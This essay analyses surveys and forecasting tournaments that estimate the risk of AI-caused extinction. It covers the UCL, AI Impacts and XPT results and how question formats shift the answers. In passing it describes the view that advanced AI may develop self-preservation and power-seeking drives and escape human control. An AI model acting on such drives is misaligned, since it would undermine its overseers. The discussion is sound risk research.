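A group at University College London (UCL) disagrees with this whole approach. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the group ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had posted papers in AI-related fields to an online repository. They offered no payment and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of those invited. The response rate given in the paper is 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

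O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 written replies into 51 categories. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers. Of their respondents, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

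The 3% is consistent with the 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. Few drivers would name death in a crash as their main worry about owning a car. Most would probably name the cost of repairs or fuel, but they would still wear a seat belt. Similarly, a researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and puts extinction at 5% may well name misinformation. Every respondent could put extinction at 5% without any of them naming it as their main worry.

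The 3% also looks smaller than it is because the replies were so scattered that even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 11%. A further 4% concerned whether people can control AI or align it with human values, a worry that overlaps heavily with existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% therefore "doesn't tell the full story", although she thinks these fears remain a small part of the picture. Some of the people who named malicious use may also have been thinking of catastrophes, such as engineered viruses, but few gave details.

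The 87% also doesn't show that researchers consider disaster very unlikely. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well on balance but also saw a substantial risk of calamity. Whether AI's benefits exceed its risks is also a different question from whether a further precaution is worthwhile.

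O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability questions. They argue that Grace and colleagues treated respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, when building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting what those systems will do to humanity. They also think that asking for the probability of extinction imposes one idea of risk on people who may have quite different concerns, and hides how uncertain and divided those people are. They point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

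Grace answers the forecasting objection in the *FAQ*. She agrees that the estimates are unreliable and that people should treat them as rough. But many people used to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She says even rough guesses show that this assumption is false. She also argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully already depends on a guess about the size of its benefits and harms. AI Impacts would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

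Grace has the stronger argument when the purpose is to choose a precaution, because the break-even rule requires a probability and a list of worries doesn't include one. The complaint about hidden disagreement applies more to the headlines than to the survey, since Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers, including the one in ten respondents who put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad outcome. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a number given on request is weak evidence of what someone believes. Most respondents to the 2023 survey had not thought deeply about the subject, and many might never have mentioned extinction without a prompt.

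Some critics suspect that respondents who say 5% mean something far smaller, because people handle small probabilities badly and answer differently when the format changes. Grace replies that someone whose true guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny probability. Her reply is persuasive about rounding, but it doesn't rule out that respondents had no particular number in mind and picked one that sounded suitably cautious.

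The UCL survey also found support for precautions, though not ones aimed at extinction. More than 65% of respondents wanted some limit on AI companies' freedom to train their models on publicly available text and images. Among academics, 47% said that companies should need the original creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of researchers in industry. Such a rule would be very expensive for the companies. Two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Although only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry and 9% thought the risks of AI exceed the benefits, many supported burdensome rules for other reasons.

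### Overstated, but still worth worrying about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements.

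The two views are compatible. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% may think that colleagues who say 50% are exaggerating and still find 5% alarming. On average, industry respondents leaned towards agreeing with both statements, though there were fewer than 20 of them.

Field finds that beliefs about AI fall into two clusters. People in the first group see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The second group sees advanced AI as an agent that may escape control because it will develop drives towards self-preservation and power. People in the first group generally want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. Field defines AGI as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research.

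That last correlation is what we should expect if people are making sound decisions. Delaying AGI requires sacrifices, and people who think the danger is greater are more willing to make them. Saying that researchers should be concerned requires much less sacrifice, and opinions on it differ less. On a five-point scale, the average safety researcher and the average industry respondent were two points apart on whether the risks are overstated, but only one point apart on whether researchers should be concerned.

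The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Field concludes that communicating the risks should start with explaining such concepts.

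Familiarity may well change some minds, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which probably selected for concern as well as knowledge. Grace and colleagues found a similar but modest pattern in their much larger group, where respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. The gap would probably be bigger if ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for low estimates.

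### Why support for safety research is so broad

More safety research is cheap enough that almost anyone should want it. Suppose a research programme costs 0.01% of a year's national income, about $3 billion in the United States, and removes one-hundredth of the risk. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of income, the programme breaks even at a probability of 0.0001 / (0.01 × 100), or 0.01%. A researcher's estimate of 5% is 500 times that level, and an estimate of 0.1% is still ten times it. These inputs are guesses, but their combined error would have to exceed a factor of 500 before a 5% estimate conflicted with support for more research.

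This is also why errors in the 5% hardly matter here. The survey's framing effects are far too small to push a typical answer below the break-even point. Grace and colleagues also tested the wording of the priority question by giving half of the respondents an extra example of safety research, on reducing bias in AI models, and found no significant difference.

Sound judgement about extinction probably doesn't fully explain this support, however. The questionnaire defined safety research as any AI research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI, and its examples ranged from existential risk to policy research on how to spread the benefits. Someone who considers extinction impossible could answer "more" because they worry about misinformation, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large majorities thought the same about the manipulation of public opinion,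 authoritarian control and economic inequality.

The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two. So something other than a rising estimate of the worst case seems to have increased support, plausibly growing concern about more ordinary harms. But the 2016 figure rests on only 167 answers, and we can't tell from the trend what any individual was thinking.

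Hedging adds little to the explanation, because the measure is so cheap and the answers are anonymous. A general preference for research may not explain the support either, since most of these respondents don't specialise in safety and some of the money could be taken from their own projects.

The most likely explanation is therefore that researchers support more safety research both because they rightly judge it worth its low cost and because they worry about other harms from AI. How much each reason contributes will remain unknown until someone compares the researchers who put the risk of catastrophe near 0% with the rest.

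Support is weaker when the questions involve a trade-off. The survey presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI will pursue the goal it was given even when this conflicts with what people actually want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when asked how valuable it is to work on it today, compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more valuable and 30% said less. Part of the drop from the 70% who want more safety research may be because Russell's problem is only one part of AI safety. Part of it is probably because respondents had to compare the work with other problems, which the priority question didn't require.

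Slowing AI down would require a much greater sacrifice than more safety research would, and researchers are almost evenly divided on it. Grace and colleagues asked 675 of them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and 27% preferred the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower". The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not let less careful rivals take the lead.

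These totals also do not show that researchers with low estimates of the risk want a slowdown, because the 35% who preferred slower progress could all be among the 38% who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The majority for slowing or stopping in the 2026 survey that Sandle described may mean that opinion has hardened since 2023, but the two questions are too different to measure a change. The earlier question was about what speed would make respondents feel optimistic, not what governments should do, and its listed answers did not include a pause or a ban.

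## Superforecasters: a 0.38% risk of extinction and the largest share of the next dollar

Few of the AI researchers behind the 5% median had thought hard about the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants spent months on such estimates. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election. The experts mostly studied AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change.

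The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. But when the organisers asked the superforecasters to divide some extra money among threats to humanity, AI got the largest share.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, described its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. Then superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the last each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. They also wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found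 most useful.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and earned more the closer those predictions were.

Karger and his colleagues found some evidence that this works in a test on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers were soon known. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the 0.38% comes from a separate question about participants' own beliefs, which carried no such reward.

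The AI figures below come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the tournament with the Institute, and the nuclear figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
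| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

The AI experts' 3% isn't directly comparable with the AI researchers' 5%, because the researchers' questions also covered outcomes such as permanent disempowerment. The 3% also comes from only 29 people, who weren't typical of their field. The organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. The superforecasters who took part may also be more worried than superforecasters in general, since Karger says three others declined because they thought the experts were wrong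 about these risks.

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

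That may be part of the explanation, but some participants gave more mundane reasons. They said there were too many questions, teammates often wrote hasty notes, and written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so there can't have been much debate on many of the teams.

### Three ways to divide the money

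The organisers asked participants three allocation questions in surveys before and after the tournament. In the first, participants divided an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk among a list of topics. In the second, they divided the time of 100 new researchers who could all do useful work in many fields. In the third, they imagined that nobody, public or private, was yet funding efforts to avoid catastrophes, and said what fraction of $50 billion they would give to each area.

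Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that superforecasters' final answers on the $50 billion put nuclear risk first and AI second. In both surveys, both groups also gave AI a smaller percentage on the $50 billion question than on the other two. A topic could come first on a list of five with only 21%.

Hadshar's explanation is that the first two questions are marginal and the third is absolute. A marginal question is about where a little more would do the most good, given what people already spend. An absolute question is about how to divide everything. The best use of the next dollar depends on

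size of the risk × fraction of the risk that the dollar removes

and the second factor is usually larger where few people have worked on the problem, because the cheap and obvious things remain to be done.

Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of the original risk, and that this fraction is the same for AI and nuclear weapons. A superforecaster who cares only about catastrophes, and puts the risk at 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, should then give the next dollar to AI as long as the world spends less than about half as much on AI risk as on nuclear risk. With the same beliefs, a superforecaster dividing $50 billion between the two risks, with nothing yet spent on either, should split it in proportion to their size, giving about $17 billion to AI and $33 billion to nuclear weapons.

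*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* estimates the value of reducing these risks up to 2050. If a statistical life is valued at $7 million, removing one-hundredth of the risk of catastrophe is worth about $8.4 billion for AI and $21 billion for nuclear weapons. Spending on AI would be the better use of money if removing a hundredth of its risk cost less than 40% of what it costs to do the same for nuclear weapons. That is plausible for a young field, but there may be no known way to reduce AI risk by that much, however much is spent.

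Neglect isn't the only possible explanation, because the questions also differ in what the money was for. The $10,000 was for avoiding existential risk, while the $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophes. Superforecasters considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who took the wording literally could put AI first for the $10,000 and nuclear weapons first for the $50 billion without thinking about current spending.

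Whether AI or nuclear weapons are the greater threat also depends on how much worse extinction is than a lesser catastrophe. If lesser catastrophes caused by AI and by nuclear weapons are equally bad, AI is the greater threat only if extinction is more than about seven times as bad as one of them. Counting only deaths, extinction is ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills exactly 10% of humanity, so AI comes first. If a typical catastrophe kills 20%, extinction is only five times as bad, and nuclear weapons come first. Because the two threats are so close, it isn't surprising that superforecasters put AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament and nuclear weapons first after it.

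### Restricting AI is another matter

These answers show how participants rank AI among the threats to humanity, but not whether they think AI risk is worth spending much money on. Someone else had already set aside the $10,000, and participants could not choose to keep it or spend it on schools. A person who thought every risk on the list was negligible would still have had to rank one first.

The organisers also didn't ask whether anybody should license, slow or ban AI. The earlier example, in which a catastrophe costs 100 years of income and a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, gives some idea of what the forecasts imply. At 0.38%, the most society should pay is 3.8% of a year's income, or two weeks' worth. For the United States that is about $1.1 trillion. At the AI experts' 3%, the limit is about 16 weeks' income. The two groups should therefore agree on almost any research budget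 likely to come up.

Superforecasters and AI experts should disagree about a pause, at least if they expect a great deal from AI. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of humanity. If a catastrophe short of extinction would kill a fifth of humanity, the superforecasters' estimates imply an expected loss of 0.38% + 1.75% × 0.2, or about 0.73% of humanity. Even a year's delay that removed the entire risk would therefore be expected to lose slightly more of the people now alive than it saved. By the same calculation, the AI experts' estimates imply an expected loss of about 4.8%, so for them the delay would be worthwhile if it removed about a sixth of the risk.

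Superforecasters may not expect that much from AI. They gave a 2–3% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. Someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy should probably also doubt that it will end most disease, and would therefore expect to lose much less from a delay. Someone can thus think both that the risk is low and that a precaution would sacrifice little.

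The 0.38% may also be low partly because superforecasters expected precautions. Williams notes that participants gave all-things-considered estimates, so they had to guess which policies governments would adopt. The arguments that teams recorded for a low risk included claims that regulation would work and that people wouldn't hand control of critical systems to AI. A superforecaster who relied on those arguments would estimate a higher risk for a world without regulation, and should use that estimate when judging whether to regulate.

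### The record since 2022

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
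|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how fast carbon capture would grow, so a general tendency to underestimate technology doesn't explain these results. But the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all of them.

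The Institute found no support for the conclusion that the superforecasters' extinction estimates were also too low. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with better short-range records were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

Some of the superforecasters' own answers suggest a higher figure, however. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or that transform the world as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median risk of extinction by 2100 of 1% on this assumption, compared with 0.225% without it. Their median for 2200 on the same assumption was 3%. If AI can cause extinction only once AGI exists, the medians for 2100 imply that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability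 of at most 23%.

That is hard to reconcile with their median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system. It doesn't prove a mistake, because the definitions differ and separate medians needn't be consistent. But someone who trusts the superforecasters' judgement about risk and now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain should use their conditional estimate of 1%, which is more than four times the unconditional estimate from the same people.

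The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, who include economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Those surveys covered what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, not catastrophe. The tournament's groups had disagreed widely about catastrophe. The median probability they gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73% among superforecasters and 5% among AI experts.

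People who agree about AI progress can still disagree widely about the risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people at the extremes of the debate. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by then. The organisers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. They expected the best one to reduce the 25-point gap by about one percentage point.

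The groups were much closer on the next 1,000 years. For a broader set of outcomes, which included AI killing at least half of humanity along with a large drop in well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. So for these sceptics, "unlikely" mostly meant "unlikely this century". Rodriguez took this as a reason to take many of the same precautions, but with less urgency. That seems right for research, which can take decades to produce useful results. But it's a weak argument for pausing now, because if the danger is centuries away, later generations can decide whether to pause with much better information.

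### Whether to act on doubts about one's own estimate

Karger warns that both groups could be wrong, and that the true risk need not lie between their estimates. A superforecaster who takes this seriously might support more precautions than 0.4% alone would justify. Suppose the forecaster is 90% confident in that figure but thinks there is a 10% chance that the people who say 10% are right. The probability to act on is then

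0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.36%

or about 1.4%. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from the view that the forecaster thinks is probably mistaken. Doubt in the other direction has little effect, because a risk of 0.4% can't fall very far. If the forecaster moves another 10% of the weight from 0.4% to zero, the average only drops to 1.32%.

In the example where a 0.38% risk justified spending two weeks' income to remove a tenth of the risk, a 1.36% risk justifies spending seven weeks' income. This can be sound reasoning. It is the same reasoning as buying insurance, with explicit numbers, and it doesn't require the forecaster to believe that the pessimists are right.

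But the forecaster's estimate may already include this doubt. Participants in the tournament had months to hear the other side, and a superforecaster who started at 0.1% may have moved up to 0.4% because the AI experts were more worried. Averaging again would then count the same disagreement twice. It makes sense only for someone whose 0.4% reflects only their own arguments, with no allowance for those arguments being wrong.

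The method can also justify precautions against almost any predicted catastrophe if one is free to choose the alternative estimate. A 10% weight on a 50% risk would give 5.4%, while the same weight on the 3% median of the tournament's AI experts gives only 0.66%. Both the weight and the alternative therefore need evidence. An alternative of 10% is more than three times the experts' median, but it isn't a fringe view, since nearly half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

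Some evidence also supports a lower estimate. The top fifth of superforecasters at predicting other people's answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the corresponding group of AI experts gave 0.24%. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did well on this measure because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other. The subgroups also contain only 16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts.

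Karger advises trying a decision with both 0.3% and 3% to see whether the answer changes. Sometimes it changes a lot. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to examine whether faster science is worth its dangers, and its results depend heavily on which group's forecasts one trusts.

For AI, whether the forecaster's self-doubt matters depends on the precaution. In the earlier example, the measure costing 1% of a year's income is worth taking at either estimate and the one costing five years' income is worth taking at neither, so self-doubt doesn't change the decision on either measure. It can change the decision on a measure costing a tenth of a year's income, which breaks even at a 1% risk. That measure is worth taking at 3% but not at 0.3%, and a forecaster at 0.4% who averages in the 10% view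 should support it.

Knowing how well people judge small probabilities would help with such measures, but there is very little research on this. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate more than tenfold, to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. Nobody can look up the right answer for extinction, and when the organisers surveyed the public alongside the tournament, the format of the question changed the answers by a far larger factor.

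## The same risk as a percentage and as odds: 5% or one in 15 million

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When the form asked for percentages, the graduates' median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he at first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the superforecasters and experts.

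The organisers then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. It gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The last column of the table gives each answer's value at $10 million per statistical life.

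| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Value of removing the risk, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | $500,000 or 67 cents |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | $200,000 or 33 cents |

The $500,000 can't be taken literally, since it applies a price for small risks to a large one and comes to nearly six times US GDP per person. But even a rough version of this gap is big enough to reverse the verdict on the precaution that is easiest to justify. The $3 billion safety research programme in the earlier example broke even at a probability of 0.01%, which is far below the AI researchers' 5% but 3,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million.

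The relative size of the risks changed much less. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. If that is typical, surveys are a better guide to which threat should get additional money than to how much the threats should get in total.

### The odds or the examples

The new form changed two things at once, so either the odds or the examples could have lowered the answers. Everyone also answered in percentages first, and some people may have thought harder the second time.

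A follow-up suggests that the examples affected people's answers. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger says these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 10 million" roughly means "very unlikely", and it would be a mistake to use it in a cost-benefit calculation.

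Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the odds alone would have a large effect, because people usually see odds for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Another suspected that the examples were responsible, and proposed showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group only common events as odds, which are the comparisons needed to separate the two explanations.

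It's also unclear from the medians how many people changed their answers. If nearly half of the graduates had already given tiny percentages, a few more such answers could have pulled the median down. Karger describes the drop as tremendous, though, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

For extinction from any cause, the odds answer is almost certainly too low. If humanity had a 1-in-15-million chance of dying out in each 78-year period, it could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about one million. We can't check the answer for AI in the same way because AI has no long record to compare with.

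The percentages may be just as far off in the other direction. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She was asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. As he recalls, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%.

### Whether experts would do the same

In 2024 Karger said that his team hadn't yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them, because most of the experts had already thought the question through and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of 10,000, it would become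 about 1 in 330,000, close to the chance of dying from lightning.

The superforecasters' other answers offer some support for the employee's view. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they gave very small numbers even when answering in percentages. But they and the experts may have had anchors of their own (numbers that pull an estimate towards them). The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

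Experts in a subject can also find a probability scale hard to use. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to mark probabilities about cancer patients on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They complained that the line gave them very little guidance, and when they had to put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them to look neat.

The survey of graduates also weakens Grace's argument that AI researchers whose true guess was tiny, such as 0.0001%, wouldn't have answered 5%. The graduates' median answer was 5% as a percentage but well below 0.0001% as odds. Researchers may be more consistent than graduates, but someone would have to test that.

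### Why small probabilities are unstable

People tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then overestimate its probability. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory for this instability and calls it a "Heisenberg effect". Asking for the probability may change the belief the question was meant to measure.

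Polls about AI fit this pattern. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov gave people a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only when someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up. In its earlier US survey, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, compared with the graduates' 2%.

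A percentage form also encourages whole numbers from 1 to 99, because anything below 1% needs decimals. Some of those whole numbers may not be estimates. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people often answer 50%, as in "fifty-fifty", when they have no idea. Such answers can badly distort the mean. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%.

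The format also affects how people read probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments that showed people the same risk in different forms. Freeman and colleagues found that "5%" seems less risky than "1 in 20", and Denes-Raj and colleagues found that "1 in 20" seems less risky than "10 in 200". If 1 in 20 feels worse than 5%, a person who wants to express the same level of worry will choose longer odds. The graduates did give longer odds, but this effect seems much too weak to explain a factor of 750,000.

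Some readers also mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A worried respondent who made this mistake would enter a large X and appear unconcerned. The list of examples should have prevented most of these errors.

Numeracy, or skill with numbers and probabilities, also makes a difference. In a standard test question reproduced in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. The test-taker has to work out the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red, which is 50%. In 2006 Ellen Peters and colleagues found that less numerate people saw a psychiatric patient as more dangerous when they read that 10 in 100 such patients become violent than when they read that 10% do. The format made little difference to more numerate people. But the people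 whose answers fell so far in the tournament's public survey were all college graduates, so a good education is evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

Researchers can test which forms produce the most accurate estimates for rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had found some forms more accurate than others, though it had only a few hundred participants and the result might not replicate. Even a form that works for lightning might not work for extinction, which has no known frequency.

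### Whether policy views move with the number

Karger says the way a survey asks for the probability may strongly affect people's views about what to do, or may not affect them at all. The closest evidence comes from a Harvard audience whose estimates changed for a reason other than how the question was asked.

In March 2026, about 180 people attended an event with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both.

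| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence in the estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

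The estimates and the priority both rose, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. The talk could have raised both directly, and Kestin and Soares don't report whether the people who raised their estimates were the ones who came to agree more strongly. Agreement also had little room to grow, since 93% agreed at the start.

The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was about ten times that of the AI researchers. The study had no comparison group that missed the talk, and one of the two investigators was the speaker. Some people may have felt they should look persuaded, even on an anonymous form.

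Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the survey's format may have contributed to the high estimates. People chose from seven labelled ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest range, "under 5%", covered both 4% and 1 in 15 million. The next, 5–20%, was labelled "unlikely", so someone who simply thought a catastrophe unlikely might have chosen it because of the label. Schneider and colleagues point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything from 0% to 33%.

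### A confused person or a poor measurement

Suppose a graduate would pay $100 to halve the risk of extinction from AI. If they have just put that risk at 2%, halving it is worth $100,000 at $10 million per life, so the payment looks very modest. If they have just put it at 1 in 30 million, halving it is worth 17 cents, and the payment looks absurdly high. The same person could give either answer without any change in their attitude to AI. So before concluding that someone's policy views conflict with their p(doom), we need some reason to think they would give a similar number if the question were asked differently.

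But this also makes it harder to show that people are being reasonable. If a questionnaire produced the 5%, that number can't be the reason someone supports a precaution, even if it would have been a good one.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has established its probability. Some of its defenders see unreliable numbers as a reason for caution. As Morris describes the argument, if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. Averaging the two estimates also supports caution. A graduate who gave only 1% weight to the 2% answer, and the rest to 1 in 30 million, would act on a probability of about 0.02%, which is enough to justify the $3 billion research programme.

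Like the superforecaster's averaging, though, this works for almost any danger, because people will give a percentage for nearly anything if asked. So the case for precautions against AI in particular has to rest on evidence about AI.

An experiment could show whether support for precautions depends on the probability people give. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, which would estimate the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage or as odds, with or without examples of rare events. Everyone would then say whether they supported measures with a stated cost and effect, such as a tax of $100 per person that halves that risk. Researchers would tell them that the measures do nothing about lost jobs, fraud or other harms. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in support fairly reliably.

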